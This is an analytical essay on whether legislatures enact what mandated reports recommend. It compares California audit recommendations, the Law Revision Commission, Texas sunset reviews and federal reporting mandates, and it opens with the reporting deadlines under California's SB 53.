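SB 53 requires reports from two agencies, both first due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions, including that of "frontier model". The Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

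Both agencies have owed the Legislature other reports recently. The table gives four for which there is at least some evidence of timing.

| Agency | Report | Due | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology | First inventory of high-risk automated systems | January 1, 2025 | Dated January 2025 |
| Department of Technology | Second inventory | January 1, 2026 | Public on June 12, 2026 |
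| Office of Emergency Services | Requests to position emergency resources in advance | February 1, 2025 | No filing date in August 2026 |
| Office of Emergency Services | Allocation of disaster aid | February 1, 2026 | No filing date in August 2026 |

Four reports are too few to calculate a filing rate, but the California Department of Technology's *Reports to the State Legislature* page lists 8 reports for 2023, 12 each for 2024 and 2025, and 11 for 2026 by July. The page doesn't give due dates, so it can't be used to determine how many reports were late or missing.

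Johnson reported that the California Department of Technology released the second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), to the public in mid-June, more than five months after the deadline. The committees may have received it earlier, but Senate committee staff were still relying on the first inventory in January, so they probably had not seen the new one by then.

That delay may have affected SB 1248, the bill to limit agencies' reliance on automated decisions. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill four weeks before the public learned of the state's six high-risk systems. The committee might well have held it anyway because of its cost, but the bill's supporters had to contend with an official finding that there was nothing to regulate.

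The Office of Emergency Services looks less reliable, though the evidence is patchy. In August 2026, the report on positioning resources was 18 months overdue and had no filing date in the California Office of Legislative Counsel's register entry, *Report Item 0690-101-0001 of Section 2 of the Budget Act of 2024*. The register also had no filing date for the disaster aid report. Either report could have been misfiled. Cal OES's own page, *Reports to the Legislature*, lists a disaster aid report for 2024, so the office has produced that one before. In April 2025, however, the page still described all of that year's reports as "forthcoming".

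The office must also review the state's response to each emergency the governor declares. These reviews go to emergency management organisations, not to the Legislature as such, but like the SB 53 report, they require the office to work out what happened in an incident. The California State Assembly's *AB 2475* (2026) analysis found 23 of these reviews unfinished, the oldest dating from 2017.

Part of the problem is the wording of the deadline, which is 180 days "after each declared disaster". The office takes this to mean 180 days after the declaration ends, and some declarations last more than a decade. AB 2475 proposed a separate review of the emergency response within 180 days of the declaration. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the office would need eight more staff to carry out the bill, at about $2.2 million a year.

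SB 53 sets a calendar date, so the office cannot put off the incident report by reinterpreting the deadline, although a staff shortage could still delay it. The Department of Technology will probably deliver its recommendations, but perhaps not on time. If they are as late as the second inventory was, they will probably come too late for the 2027 bills.

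## How often legislatures enact what reports recommend

Known adoption rates range from about 10% to more than 90%. The rate depends heavily on the recommendations and the counting method, so no single figure describes reports in general.

The political scientist John Johannes presented "Study and Recommend", an early study of the subject, at a conference in September 1974 and published it in the *Western Political Quarterly* in December 1976. The paper treats reporting mandates as a technique of "legislative initiation", meaning a way for Congress to get a new law started. Under a mandate to study and recommend, Congress picks the problem and the executive branch has to suggest the answer, whereas in the usual picture of American government the President proposes and Congress accepts or refuses.

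It can be hard to say who started a law. *The President Proposes and Congress Disposes* (1974) lists earlier estimates of the share of laws that began in Congress, which range from 20% to 80%. The people who made these estimates probably disagreed more about what counts as a law's beginning than about the facts. Starting with a list of recommendations and looking for laws that match them avoids this problem.

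Few people have measured how often legislatures enact what reports recommend. The Congressional Research Service suggests only that reports on difficult or new subjects sometimes give members ideas for bills. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) surveyed the codes of all fifty states in what they call the first empirical assessment of reporting requirements, but statutes don't show what legislatures did with the reports they required.

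### California's audit recommendations

The best recent count covers California's State Auditor, who examines state programmes and recommends changes to agencies and the Legislature. Statutes require some of the audits, but others begin when a legislator requests one and the Joint Legislative Audit Committee approves it. Not all the recommendations therefore come from mandated reports, but they face the same obstacles once they reach lawmakers.

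In 2026, CBS News' *They didn't just ignore audit warnings* reported that California lawmakers had not enacted about three-quarters of the audit recommendations addressed to them, leaving more than 300 outstanding. More than 60 bills based on audit findings had died, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed at least a dozen more.

No official list existed for the whole period. CBS News' *California's Unfinished Business* explains that reporters used public records to compile a decade of recommendations to the Legislature, along with the related bills and their outcomes. The articles do not explain how the reporters classified recommendations that lawmakers enacted only in part, and that choice could change the result considerably.

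Most of the failed recommendations were probably never in a bill, although the investigation's headline is about bills that lawmakers "quietly killed". If the 300 failures are three quarters of the total, there were about 400 recommendations and lawmakers enacted about 100. About 72 bills died or were vetoed. If each carried one recommendation, about 228 of the 300 failures were never in a bill, and even with two per bill, the figure would be about half.

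| | One recommendation per failed bill | Two per failed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 100 | 100 |
| In a bill that failed | 72 | 144 |
| Never in a bill | 228 | 156 |
| Share enacted, of those that were in a bill | 58% | 41% |

These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and several bills may have dealt with the same recommendation. But they suggest that an audit recommendation has a fair chance of becoming law once a legislator puts it in a bill, and that the most common reason recommendations fail is that no legislator does so. That chance must be partly due to legislators choosing the recommendations they expect to pass, so bills based on the rest would probably do worse.

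Some of the failed bills ran into disagreements among legislators, and others into resistance from state agencies. Committees held some without a public vote, including on the suspense file, where SB 1248 also ended. According to CBS News, this often means that the leaders of the Democratic majority did not support the bill. That fits the theory that a chair or party leader can be a veto player, although a bill can also fail on the suspense file because of its cost alone.

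### Why agencies carry out more of their recommendations

California's agencies carry out roughly three out of four of the auditor's recommendations to them, almost exactly the reverse of the Legislature's record. (Elsewhere in the same article, CBS News gives the agencies' figure as more than 80%.) Under a 2006 law, the auditor must report each year on recommendations that agencies have not implemented after one year. The agencies must publicly explain why or say when they intend to comply, but nobody has to give an explanation when the Legislature fails to act.

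The comparison is weak evidence for CBS News's conclusion that this public accountability has proved effective, though the conclusion may be right. The head of an agency can change a procedure or retrain staff with one decision, whereas a change in the law needs a sponsor and the approval of a committee, two houses and a governor. Agencies would probably carry out more of their recommendations than legislators do even if they never had to explain themselves. A better test would compare the agencies' record before and after 2006, and ideally separate the recommendations they could carry out alone from those that needed new money.

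### The auditor's discontinued list

California once had a system for lawmakers similar to the one for agencies, but lawmakers had no duty to reply. Elaine Howle, the State Auditor until the end of 2021, voluntarily published a yearly list of every unresolved recommendation to the Legislature. Each entry included the policy committee responsible, whether anyone had introduced a bill, and whether the bill had stalled, passed or been vetoed.

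The list let a new committee member find out what earlier audits had recommended in the committee's field without reading them all, and it showed interest groups which committee to lobby. It did not require the committee to do anything.

The auditor's office stopped producing the lists in 2022, after Newsom had appointed Grant Parks to succeed Howle. It told CBS News that it did so to "optimize the use of auditor resources" and that the recommendations remained available on its website. The office upgraded the site in January 2024. The new search tool can sort recommendations by subject, agency and year, but it has no dedicated search for those addressed to the Legislature. When CBS News searched for public safety, the tool returned four audit reports with two visible recommendations to lawmakers. Other reports from the previous five years contained dozens more.

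The loss matters more in a legislature with high turnover. CBS News puts the share of new members at nearly a third in one article and nearly half in the other. Either way, many members took office after the auditor made the recommendations.

It is not clear that the list led to more laws. Lawmakers left many recommendations unresolved while Howle was publishing it. All the audit-related vetoes that CBS News identified date from those years, and it found no sign of any since Parks's appointment. The governor may have become more willing to sign such bills, or the Legislature may be passing fewer of them. The recommendations may also have changed. At Parks's first hearing before the audit committee, the chair said that audits had sometimes created an adversarial relationship between the Legislature and the governor's side, and Parks then spoke of "working with the Administration" and a "balanced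 tone".

Comparing recommendations from before and after 2022 would help if each group had the same number of years to become law. A drop in the share that legislators put into bills would be the clearest sign that the list had been useful, because its main purpose was to help legislators find recommendations.

### Four rounds of proposals to Congress

Comparisons between different bodies usually involve different kinds of question. Between 1980 and 1998, however, Congress considered nearly the same question four times, each time with a list of reporting mandates that officials thought it should repeal or change. Earlier laws had required two of these lists. A 1974 law required the proposals behind the 1980 act, and the 1995 act on reports required the President to identify more mandates to repeal or change, which led to the 1998 act.

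Pray gives enough figures to work out an adoption rate for 1980, 1982 and 1998, and GAO's figures supply the one for 1986.

| Act | Reports proposed for repeal or change | Reports in the act | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 260 | 131 | About 50% |
| 1982 | About 200 | 77 | About 40% |
| 1986 | 240 | 23 | 10% |
| 1998 | 400 | 187 | 47% |

The 1980 total is inferred from three figures: committees struck 104 reports from the list, the Government Operations Committee struck another 25, and 131 were left. In all, Congress accepted about 38% of some 1,100 proposals. That is not very high for recommendations that cost nothing and were expected to save agencies work.

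The rate varied fivefold even though the subject and the legislature were the same. How the lists were prepared may explain part of the difference. GAO helped to compile the first list, and Congress presumably trusted its own audit office more than the agencies that wanted to stop doing the work. GAO found that in 1986 the agencies properly justified very few of their proposals.

Another possible explanation is that in 1980 and 1982 committees gave up the reports they cared least about, so those that remained in 1986 were harder to cut. By 1998 they had sixteen years of newer mandates to choose from. Congress created 575 in 1986 alone, according to the head of GAO. A body that makes proposals on the same subject every year should expect its adoption rate to fall once the easiest recommendations have been adopted, even if its work is as good as ever.

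In each round for which Pray describes the procedure, committees could strike reports in their own field from the proposals. The proposals therefore had to get past the people who had asked for the reports, or their successors. Few recommendations face opponents so well placed to block them, so the rates may be lower than they would be for a technical change in which no committee had a stake.

Some of the repeals did not last. In 2001 Sean O'Keefe of the Office of Management and Budget noted that Congress had imposed more than 250 new reporting requirements in the two years after the latest acts. Many restored requirements it had just eliminated. An adoption rate calculated on the day of the 1998 act would count those repeals as successes.

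### Bodies that draft bills or repeat their advice

The California Law Revision Commission has a much better record. It counts more than 90% of its recommendations as enacted by the Legislature in whole or in substantial part. The commission looks for defects and outdated rules in the law, mainly in subjects such as evidence, trusts and probate. It consults lawyers and other affected groups on a tentative recommendation before issuing a final one. The final recommendation includes the text of a bill, so a legislator who likes it has little left to write.

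Having a ready-made bill probably helps, since so many of the auditor's recommendations seem to fail because they never get into a bill. But it can't explain the whole difference, because on the rough estimates above, only about half of the audit recommendations that did get into a bill became law. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the commission's less contentious subjects and its consultation. Few voters or companies have strong feelings about the order of sections in the probate code, and anyone who does can object before the commission settles on a proposal.

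The National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the Internal Revenue Service, must report to Congress every year and recommend legislation where it would solve taxpayers' problems. The office collects its legislative proposals in a volume called the Purple Book and often repeats those that Congress has not enacted. This makes an adoption rate hard to define. If Congress enacts a proposal in the fifth year it appears, the rate is one out of one if the repeats count as a single recommendation, or one out of five if each appearance counts separately. Congress also tends to enact proposals in batches. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 included several of the Advocate's proposals, so a count made in 2018 would have shown a lower adoption rate than one made a year later.

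GAO directs most of its recommendations to agencies and calls those for Congress "matters for congressional consideration". Its best-known measure is the share of recommendations carried out within four years, usually around three in four. Because most of the recommendations go to agencies, that figure is closer to the California agencies' rate than to the lawmakers', and it is a poor estimate of how often Congress enacts what GAO suggests.

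### Why the rates are hard to compare

Lawmakers choose the questions for both the auditor and the Law Revision Commission. The audit committee approves requests for audits, and the Legislature authorises the commission's topics, so the usual explanation, that lawmakers act on questions they have chosen themselves, would not account for the gap between the two. One difference is that a single committee can approve an audit, perhaps at the request of a member who wants to expose an agency's failings, while the commission generally needs a resolution from both houses. A request with wider support at the start should be more likely to lead to legislation.

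The count also misses recommendations that agencies make outside their reports. *Bureaucrats as Lawmakers* (2020) tracks bills that members of 11 state legislatures introduced at the request of agency officials, and notes that officials frequently help write the laws that govern them. An agency that badly wants a change can ask a friendly legislator to introduce a bill without waiting for a report. If agencies pursue their most promising ideas this way, the ones left in reports will be less promising, and the adoption rate will understate agencies' influence over legislation.

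Authors can raise their success rate by recommending more modest changes. Caygill studied committees of the UK Parliament that review how existing laws are working and found that they mostly make weaker recommendations, which are more likely to be accepted. Acceptance in that study means that the government agreed to a recommendation, not that a new statute was enacted. Still, any body that publishes its success rate has the same incentive. A commission that recommends ten minor corrections and sees nine enacted has a better rate than one that recommends ten major reforms and sees three enacted, though the three may matter far more.

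The adoption rate also depends on what counts as one recommendation. The Law Revision Commission may put a revision of hundreds of sections into a single recommendation, which counts as one success if the Legislature passes most of it. An auditor might list five changes to one programme separately, so that if the bill containing them dies, there are five failures. The rate depends on how partial adoption is counted, too. If a legislature enacts two recommendations out of ten in full and three in part, the adoption rate is 20% if only full adoption counts, 50% if any adoption counts and 35% if each partial adoption counts as half. The commission's standard, "in whole or in substantial part", is more generous than counting only full adoption.

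How long lawmakers have had to act can matter just as much. CBS News counted a decade of recommendations together, so the newest had had much less time than the oldest. If ten equal batches are between one and ten years old, and lawmakers enact 5% of whatever is outstanding each year, the share of a batch that has become law after *t* years is 1 − 0.95*ᵗ*. That is 5% for the newest batch, 40% for the oldest and 24% overall. "One in four" is therefore compatible with lawmakers eventually enacting 40% or more. It is also compatible with their enacting a quarter in the first two years and nothing afterwards, which seems at least as plausible given how quickly attention moves on. The rate for each year's batch would show which is closer to the truth.

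How often legislatures seem to enact recommendations can depend on how long one waits before counting, as GAO's own advice on reporting mandates shows. Its 1981 recommendation for a tracking system was a failure after four years. After 41 years it was arguably a partial success, because the 2022 law on a public collection does part of what GAO wanted. But crediting the 1981 report with the law would be hard to justify.

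### When refusing a recommendation is the right decision

A low adoption rate may mean that lawmakers have good judgement. Auditors look for problems in particular programmes and don't have to balance a state budget, so some of their recommendations will not be worth the money. Newsom argued in several veto messages that the additional oversight was unnecessary or the changes too costly, and either could be true. Brian Jones, the Republican leader in the State Senate, defended the audits as unbiased, but an unbiased auditor can still propose a law that costs more than the problem it is meant to fix.

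Readers should be careful with CBS News's claim that the failure to act resulted in "tens of billions of dollars lost, wasted, or mismanaged". Supporting it would require showing that the recommended laws would have prevented the losses, and subtracting what those laws would have cost.

The objection is strongest for the vetoed bills, because somebody considered those proposals and gave reasons for rejecting them. It is weaker for recommendations that never reached a bill, which were probably the majority. Legislators may have read and decided against some of these, but it is hard to believe they did so for 150 or more. Assemblymember John Harabedian, who chairs the audit committee, called the findings a "wake-up call", which suggests he did not think his colleagues had carefully rejected the proposals.

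Proposals to cut reports offer a rare chance to compare lawmakers' judgement with an outside opinion. According to Pray, a 1988 Congressional Research Service study of several hundred required reports found that a third were "no longer serving a useful purpose". If the sample was typical, about 1,000 of the roughly 3,000 mandates then in force were useless. Two years earlier, Congress had received a list of only 240 reports to eliminate and kept nine tenths of them. Representative Lee Hamilton, who reviewed foreign aid reports, thought most of them could go. Congress probably rejected many sound proposals in 1986, although the agencies argued so poorly that it was hard to tell which ones were sound.

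A similar check on the California recommendations would need people who know the programmes but not which proposals became law. They could grade a sample on whether each recommended law was worth its cost. An enactment rate of one in four would not be a concern if lawmakers had passed most of the good proposals and few of the bad ones, but it would be a sign of neglect if good proposals were no more likely to pass than bad ones. Later audits could provide a second test by showing whether the problems had continued in programmes where lawmakers did not change the law.

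## Reviews tied to an expiry date

Texas lawmakers enact about 80% of the changes in law that their Sunset Advisory Commission recommends, whereas California's enact only about a quarter of what their State Auditor recommends. One likely reason is that most Texas agencies under review will cease to exist unless the Legislature passes a bill to keep them. But the Texas review also comes with its own staff, a public hearing and a bill already drafted, so the expiry date may explain only part of the difference.

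### How Texas reviews an agency

A sunset review is a study done shortly before an agency, programme or law expires, to help legislators decide whether to renew it and what to change. Texas has held such reviews since 1977. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 bodies due for review over 12 years.

1. The Legislature sets an end date. It writes the date into law and can continue an agency for at most 12 years at a time.
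2. The agency evaluates itself. It sends the commission an account of its work and its problems by September of the odd-numbered year before the deadline. It must also list every report that statutes require it to write and assess whether each is still needed.
3. The commission's staff investigate and publish a report with recommendations. Until then, people can comment in confidence, so a licence holder can criticise the agency without the agency finding out.
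4. The commission holds a public hearing, where the agency responds and anyone may testify.
5. At a second meeting, the commission votes on what to recommend. It has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public, who may not be lobbyists for a profession or organisation connected with an agency under review.
6. The commission has a bill drafted to carry out its recommendations. Its staff follow the bill through the session, tell commissioners about amendments and help it pass. Lawmakers can still change or remove any recommendation.
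7. If no bill passes, the agency ends, but it has up to a year to wind up its business.

In California, an audit recommendation often fails because no legislator puts it in a bill. That can hardly happen in Texas, where the commission must have a bill drafted and the ten legislators who sit on it have already voted on the bill's contents.

The commission must also recommend whether to keep each of the agency's reporting requirements. Texas therefore reconsiders its required reports on a schedule, which Congress has found hard to do.

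### What the Texas figures count

*Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2025) gives the latest figures. In the 2025 session, lawmakers enacted 100 of the commission's recommendations that needed a change in statute (78%) and seven of those that needed money (57%). These figures imply that the commission had made about 128 recommendations of the first kind and 12 of the second. The combined rate was 76%, down from 95% two years earlier, when all 15 sunset bills passed (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2022-23*, 2023).

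The 80% figure covers statutory recommendations since 2001. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* defines it as the share of recommendations "to the Legislature" that became law, so it excludes staff proposals that the commissioners rejected. If the staff made ten proposals, the commission rejected three, and lawmakers enacted six of the other seven, the published rate would be 86%, although only 60% of the staff's proposals became law. Since ten of the twelve commissioners are legislators, a high rate partly means that legislators agree with their colleagues.

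The count may also include many recommendations that hardly anyone would oppose. The commission applies standard ones to every agency, such as a ban on conflicts of interest for board members, and it usually recommends keeping the agency.

Reviews rarely lead to outright abolition. In 603 reviews since 1977, the commission counts 42 agencies and programmes abolished (7% of reviews) and 54 merged or transferred (9%).

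A failed sunset bill can be a sign that lawmakers took the review seriously. The sunset commission found that the Texas Lottery Commission had often been passive in critical functions, and it ordered a second review of the agency's leadership. In 2025 the Legislature let the sunset bill fail, abolished the agency, and moved the lottery to another department through a different bill. That bill contained many of the sunset commission's recommendations, banned services that buy tickets on customers' behalf, and gave the lottery a new expiry date in 2029. An adoption rate based only on the official sunset bills would count this review as a failure.

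### What happened in other states

Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Many states later dropped theirs, but counts of how many did so vary.

*Termination, Innovation and the American States*, by Daniels, summarises a survey that Richard Kearney published in *Public Administration Review* in 1990. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports a 2001 survey for a conference of state legislatures. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, by Baugus and Bose (2015), gives a third count. It is a study for the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets.

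| Count | Year of data | States that had ever adopted sunset | States that had dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney | About 1990 | 36 | 12 |
| Conference survey | 2001 | 32 of 45 that replied | 16 |
| Baugus and Bose | 2010 | 47 | 5 |

Baugus and Bose use a much broader definition, which includes states that only attach expiry dates to particular laws. Nevada and Delaware, which Kearney lists as having dropped out, were also reviewing agencies again by the time of the Mercatus study.

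Kearney found that the states that dropped sunset, except Illinois, had legislatures with little capacity for intensive reviews, usually because members were part-time and had few staff. An earlier study by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson had found that less professional legislatures were more likely to adopt sunset. The states that most wanted help with oversight were therefore often the least able to do the reviews. South Carolina dropped sunset in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than they brought in.

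Some states may have dropped their sunset laws because they had already ended the agencies that were easiest to end. Common Cause, a campaign group that promoted sunset laws, counted 271 terminated boards and agencies in the first six years. Kearney counted a total of only about 325 by January 1989, so the pace seems to have fallen from about 45 a year to about 8. More than a third of the 325 were in five states that had since dropped their sunset laws. A state's decision to repeal its law is therefore weak evidence that its reviews had achieved nothing.

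Ending agencies does not necessarily shrink a government. Florida terminated 90 agencies under its sunset law and created 104 new ones. In a 2009 dissertation, Jonathan Waller found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Baugus and Bose collected 505 more recent reviews from 11 states and found that 104 of them (21%) ended a board or law. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104, because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states, the share was 11%. In a separate sample of 15 outcomes, which they call unscientific, seven of the 12 renewals involved significant changes or recommendations. Of the other three reviews, two ended in abolition and lawmakers postponed a decision on one.

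Some researchers conclude that legislatures use sunset mainly to bargain with the executive branch. A legislature can believably threaten to let a single board expire, but not to cut a whole department's budget to discipline that board. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, said that a legislator has little chance of getting answers from an agency unless the agency needs the legislator's vote to continue.

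If this theory is right, a count of terminations misses most of the effect, because agencies that give in to the threat survive. But the theory is hard to test because it could explain either outcome. Baugus and Bose take occasional terminations as proof that the threat is credible, but a complete absence of terminations could equally mean that every agency had given in.

### Sunrise reviews, which have no expiry date

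A sunrise review is a required study of a proposed regulation, usually a proposal to license an occupation, before the legislature votes on it. Like a sunset review, it produces a report, but no law expires if legislators ignore the report.

The main evidence is the Institute for Justice's *Too Many Licenses*, which covers 494 reviews in 15 states between 1985 and 2017. The institute is a libertarian law firm that sues governments over licensing rules, so it has a stake in the results. About 80% of the reviews declined to recommend a licence. Legislatures then declined to enact 189 of 273 such licences, or 69%. (The institute also says that legislatures followed this advice in 65% of cases, and its summary does not explain the difference.)

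This looks fairly close to the Texas rate, but the two figures measure different things. A reviewer who advises against a licence is asking lawmakers not to act, and they take no action on most bills anyway. The 69% would be evidence of influence only if legislatures rejected a smaller share of unreviewed licence proposals. The institute acknowledges that more research is needed on whether states with sunrise reviews restrain licensing better than states without them.

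Reviewers and legislators may also share the same views. Arizona's reviewers recommended a new licence in 61% of reviews, far more often than reviewers in any other state, and Arizona's legislators enacted one after 64%. Maine's legislators enacted one after 15% of reviews.

A review's advice seems to lose influence over time. Legislatures that enacted a licence against a review's advice did so an average of eight years after the review. Occupational associations started at least 83% of the reviews, and some occupations sought review in the same state as many as five times. An association can keep asking until it finds a more receptive legislature, and once the licence is law, opponents have to get a bill passed to remove it.

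An expiry date makes the legislature reconsider a law without anyone first having to persuade it to do so. In the two sessions before 2025, the Texas review process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, including those for guard dog trainers and cemetery brokers. Over 100,000 people and businesses held one of the 68 types.

### How expiry dates go wrong

Lawmakers can renew rules so routinely that the expiry date has little practical effect. Every regulation in Utah expires after a year unless the legislature reauthorises it. But according to the Cicero Institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*, legislators renew them all in one bill and only have to name the exceptions. In practice, a rule continues unless somebody objects to it. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, quotes a legal scholar's judgement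 that Idaho also extends its rules "more or less automatically".

A high renewal rate does not prove that boards are being renewed without scrutiny. In Baugus and Bose's data, Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended no boards in 48 reviews, but reviewers may have found good reasons to keep them all, or used the reviews to change them. The share of renewals that changed the law would be a better measure of scrutiny.

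Legislators can use a bill that has to pass as leverage for unrelated measures. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire along with four boards that regulated psychologists, counsellors, social workers and family therapists. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate, used a stopgap bill to continue the boards as leverage for two other measures, one to limit property taxes and one to restrict which public toilets transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a bill to continue the boards. Governor Greg Abbott then called a special session, in which legislators gave the boards two more years but passed neither of Patrick's measures.

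The boards survived, but the dispute was unrelated to their performance as regulators. In 2019 lawmakers finally merged the four behavioural health boards into one body, after reviewers found backlogs in their licensing and complaints work.

Single statutes with expiry dates, such as Utah's AI law, often have no commission like the one in Texas. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had such a date and expired in 2026. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American service providers without individual warrants. The government says this collection contributes to over 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing.

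Congress had already postponed the deadline for months, according to *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026). Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed any renewal without a warrant requirement. On June 5 a procedural vote to extend the surveillance authority failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). A short extension failed in the House on June 11 as members left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The authority lapsed at the end of the next day. *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that this would be its first expiry.

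Accounts differ on why section 702 lapsed. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump picked Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), which welcomed the lapse, blamed Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass. Both may be true, since each side can withhold support for the same bill over an unrelated demand. Either way, a study of how the agencies used section 702 could not have settled a dispute over an appointment or voting.

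**Lobbying at each renewal.** Every expiry date gives interest groups another chance to change the law. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that special interests have used sunset bills to expand government and wants to remove the need to pass them. Some Texas officials had reached a similar view long before. In 1993, according to McNeely's *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*, several officials who had pushed through another attack on waste in state agencies were trying to abolish the sunset law.

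Baugus and Bose began with the hypothesis that sunset exists mainly so that legislators can extract donations and favours from regulated industries, but they found only weak support for it. Among 25 states with available information, they identified just one where party leaders took part and the committee was more partisan than the legislature. They had no data on donations around the time of a review, so they could not test the hypothesis directly or see whether industries facing a review give more to legislators on the sunset committee than to others.

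Expiry dates can cause useful laws to lapse by accident. Texas once let the board that licensed and regulated dentists expire because it and another board had not reached a compromise that legislators would accept. A dental board is now scheduled for review in 2033, so lawmakers evidently restored it.

Legislatures can limit the damage from expiry by delaying its effects. Texas agencies get a year to wind down. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a court approves collection under section 702 each year, and that collection can continue until that approval runs out, even if the law has lapsed. Some lawmakers still worried that companies would go to court rather than hand over data.

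These protections against a lapse also weaken the pressure on Congress to act. In the model of default outcomes, an expiry date works because failing to agree would have serious consequences. If surveillance continues for months after the deadline, failing to agree has little effect at first, which may be one reason Congress missed the deadline.

### Separating the date from the review

The Congressional Research Service describes a sunset law as having two parts, the threat of elimination and a framework for reviewing performance. Some of the procedures described above have only one of them.

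| Procedure | Study with recommendations | Drafted bill | Expiry date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas sunset review | Yes | Yes | Usually | 80% enacted since 2001 |
| California Law Revision Commission | Yes | Yes | No | Over 90% enacted in whole or substantial part |
| California State Auditor | Yes | No | No | About 25% enacted |
| Congress's 1995 act on required reports | No individual review | No | Yes | Many reports ended, and Congress restored some |

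Both procedures in which a report comes with a drafted bill have high adoption rates, though one of them has no expiry date. The 1995 act set an expiry date without a review of each report, and it led Congress to decide only whether to keep reports, not how to improve them. For proposals that most people accept, a drafted bill may well be enough to secure adoption without an expiry date.

An expiry date probably matters more when someone powerful wants to keep the law as it is. The Law Revision Commission mostly works on uncontroversial subjects, while the Texas sunset commission also handles prisons, lotteries and alcohol. When the Texas sunset commission reviewed the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018–19, it found laws that had barely changed since 1935, and lawmakers then cut the number of licence and permit types from 75 to 36. This is mixed evidence for expiry dates, because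 those laws had stayed much the same through four decades of sunset reviews in Texas.

Texas also reviews some bodies that it cannot abolish this way, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution. They get the same staff, hearing and drafted bill, but without the threat of abolition. Nine of the twelve bodies under review in 2025 were of this kind. Five of the eight sunset bills dealt only with such bodies, and four of those passed. The other three bills were for agencies that could expire. Two of them passed, and lawmakers replaced the third, the lottery bill, with a harsher one.

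The threat of abolition made no obvious difference to whether a bill passed, but eight bills are far too few to be sure. The four that passed without that threat concerned river authorities and had no effect on the state budget. The one that failed concerned the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces disclosure rules that apply to legislators themselves. Because the commission had no expiry date, lawmakers could let the bill die without visibly abolishing their own ethics regulator, and the next review is 12 years away.

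No study appears to have isolated the effect of an expiry date on whether recommendations become law. Bar-Siman-Tov's *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018) still described a shortage of empirical work on temporary laws. The nearest attempt may be Sobel and Dove's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* (2016), which compared review rules across all fifty states. It found that sunset provisions reduced the amount of regulation more effectively than requirements to estimate budget costs or present cheaper alternatives. Those other requirements produce analysis but don't cause anything to expire, so the result is some evidence that the date helps. But sunset provisions usually include a review as well, which makes the effect of the date hard to separate, and a state can reduce regulation without following any recommendations.

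*An Iridescent Sunset* (Quandt and Jones, 2026) examines sunset laws and economic growth, distinguishing laws that cover agencies from those that cover rules and those that governors run. According to *New Research*, a summary from the Cicero Institute, which employs Quandt, the study associates agency sunsets with a 27 to 60 percent rise in output per person over time. This is implausibly large for a procedure that mostly renews licensing boards. More likely, the states that adopted sunset laws were growing faster for other reasons. According to the summary, the threat of expiry must be credible, which fits the theory, but growth figures can't show whether lawmakers acted on a review.

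Texas probably has the records for a better test. The commission publishes the Legislature's final decisions on each agency's recommendations, and its website has reports going back to 1978. A researcher could compare similar recommendations, such as those on conflicts of interest, for bodies that could expire and bodies that could not.

A state that changed its procedure would offer an even better test. The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* notes that one state ended the automatic expiry of its agencies in 1992, so lawmakers there must now pass a bill to close one. If its reviews otherwise continued as before, a fall after 1992 in the share of recommendations enacted would be good evidence that the expiry date had made a difference.

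## Hearings, duties to respond and committees in charge

Legislatures can also try to get reports used without threatening to abolish anything, by requiring a hearing, obliging a governor or minister to respond, or putting one committee in charge of the subject. The evidence for these measures is weaker than that for expiry dates. Most of it is the opinion of people who write or order reports, and the rest is a few comparisons between states in which cause and effect are hard to separate.

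### What evaluation offices say

Most state legislatures have an office that evaluates government programmes, and the National Legislative Program Evaluation Society (NLPES) surveys these offices every few years. In NLPES's *Ensuring the Public Trust* (2025), 31 offices reported how often their legislature uses their findings in legislation or policy. Nine (29%) answered "often", 22 answered "sometimes", and none answered "rarely" or "never".

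The offices have an interest in looking useful, and some of the questions were easy to answer favorably. About 90% of the offices said their work had led to new laws or policy changes in the previous two years. The median office publishes nine reports a year, so it could answer yes if just one of about 18 reports had led to a change.

The survey does not show which practices go with frequent use because it gives only the totals for each question. Nearly every office routinely sends its reports to the relevant committees, so that can't explain why some answered "often" and others "sometimes" about use. Presentations to committees vary more, with 11 offices giving them routinely and another 10 giving them often. If most of the nine offices that answered "often" about use were among those 11, that would suggest presentations help. The society could presumably check this from the answers it already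 has.

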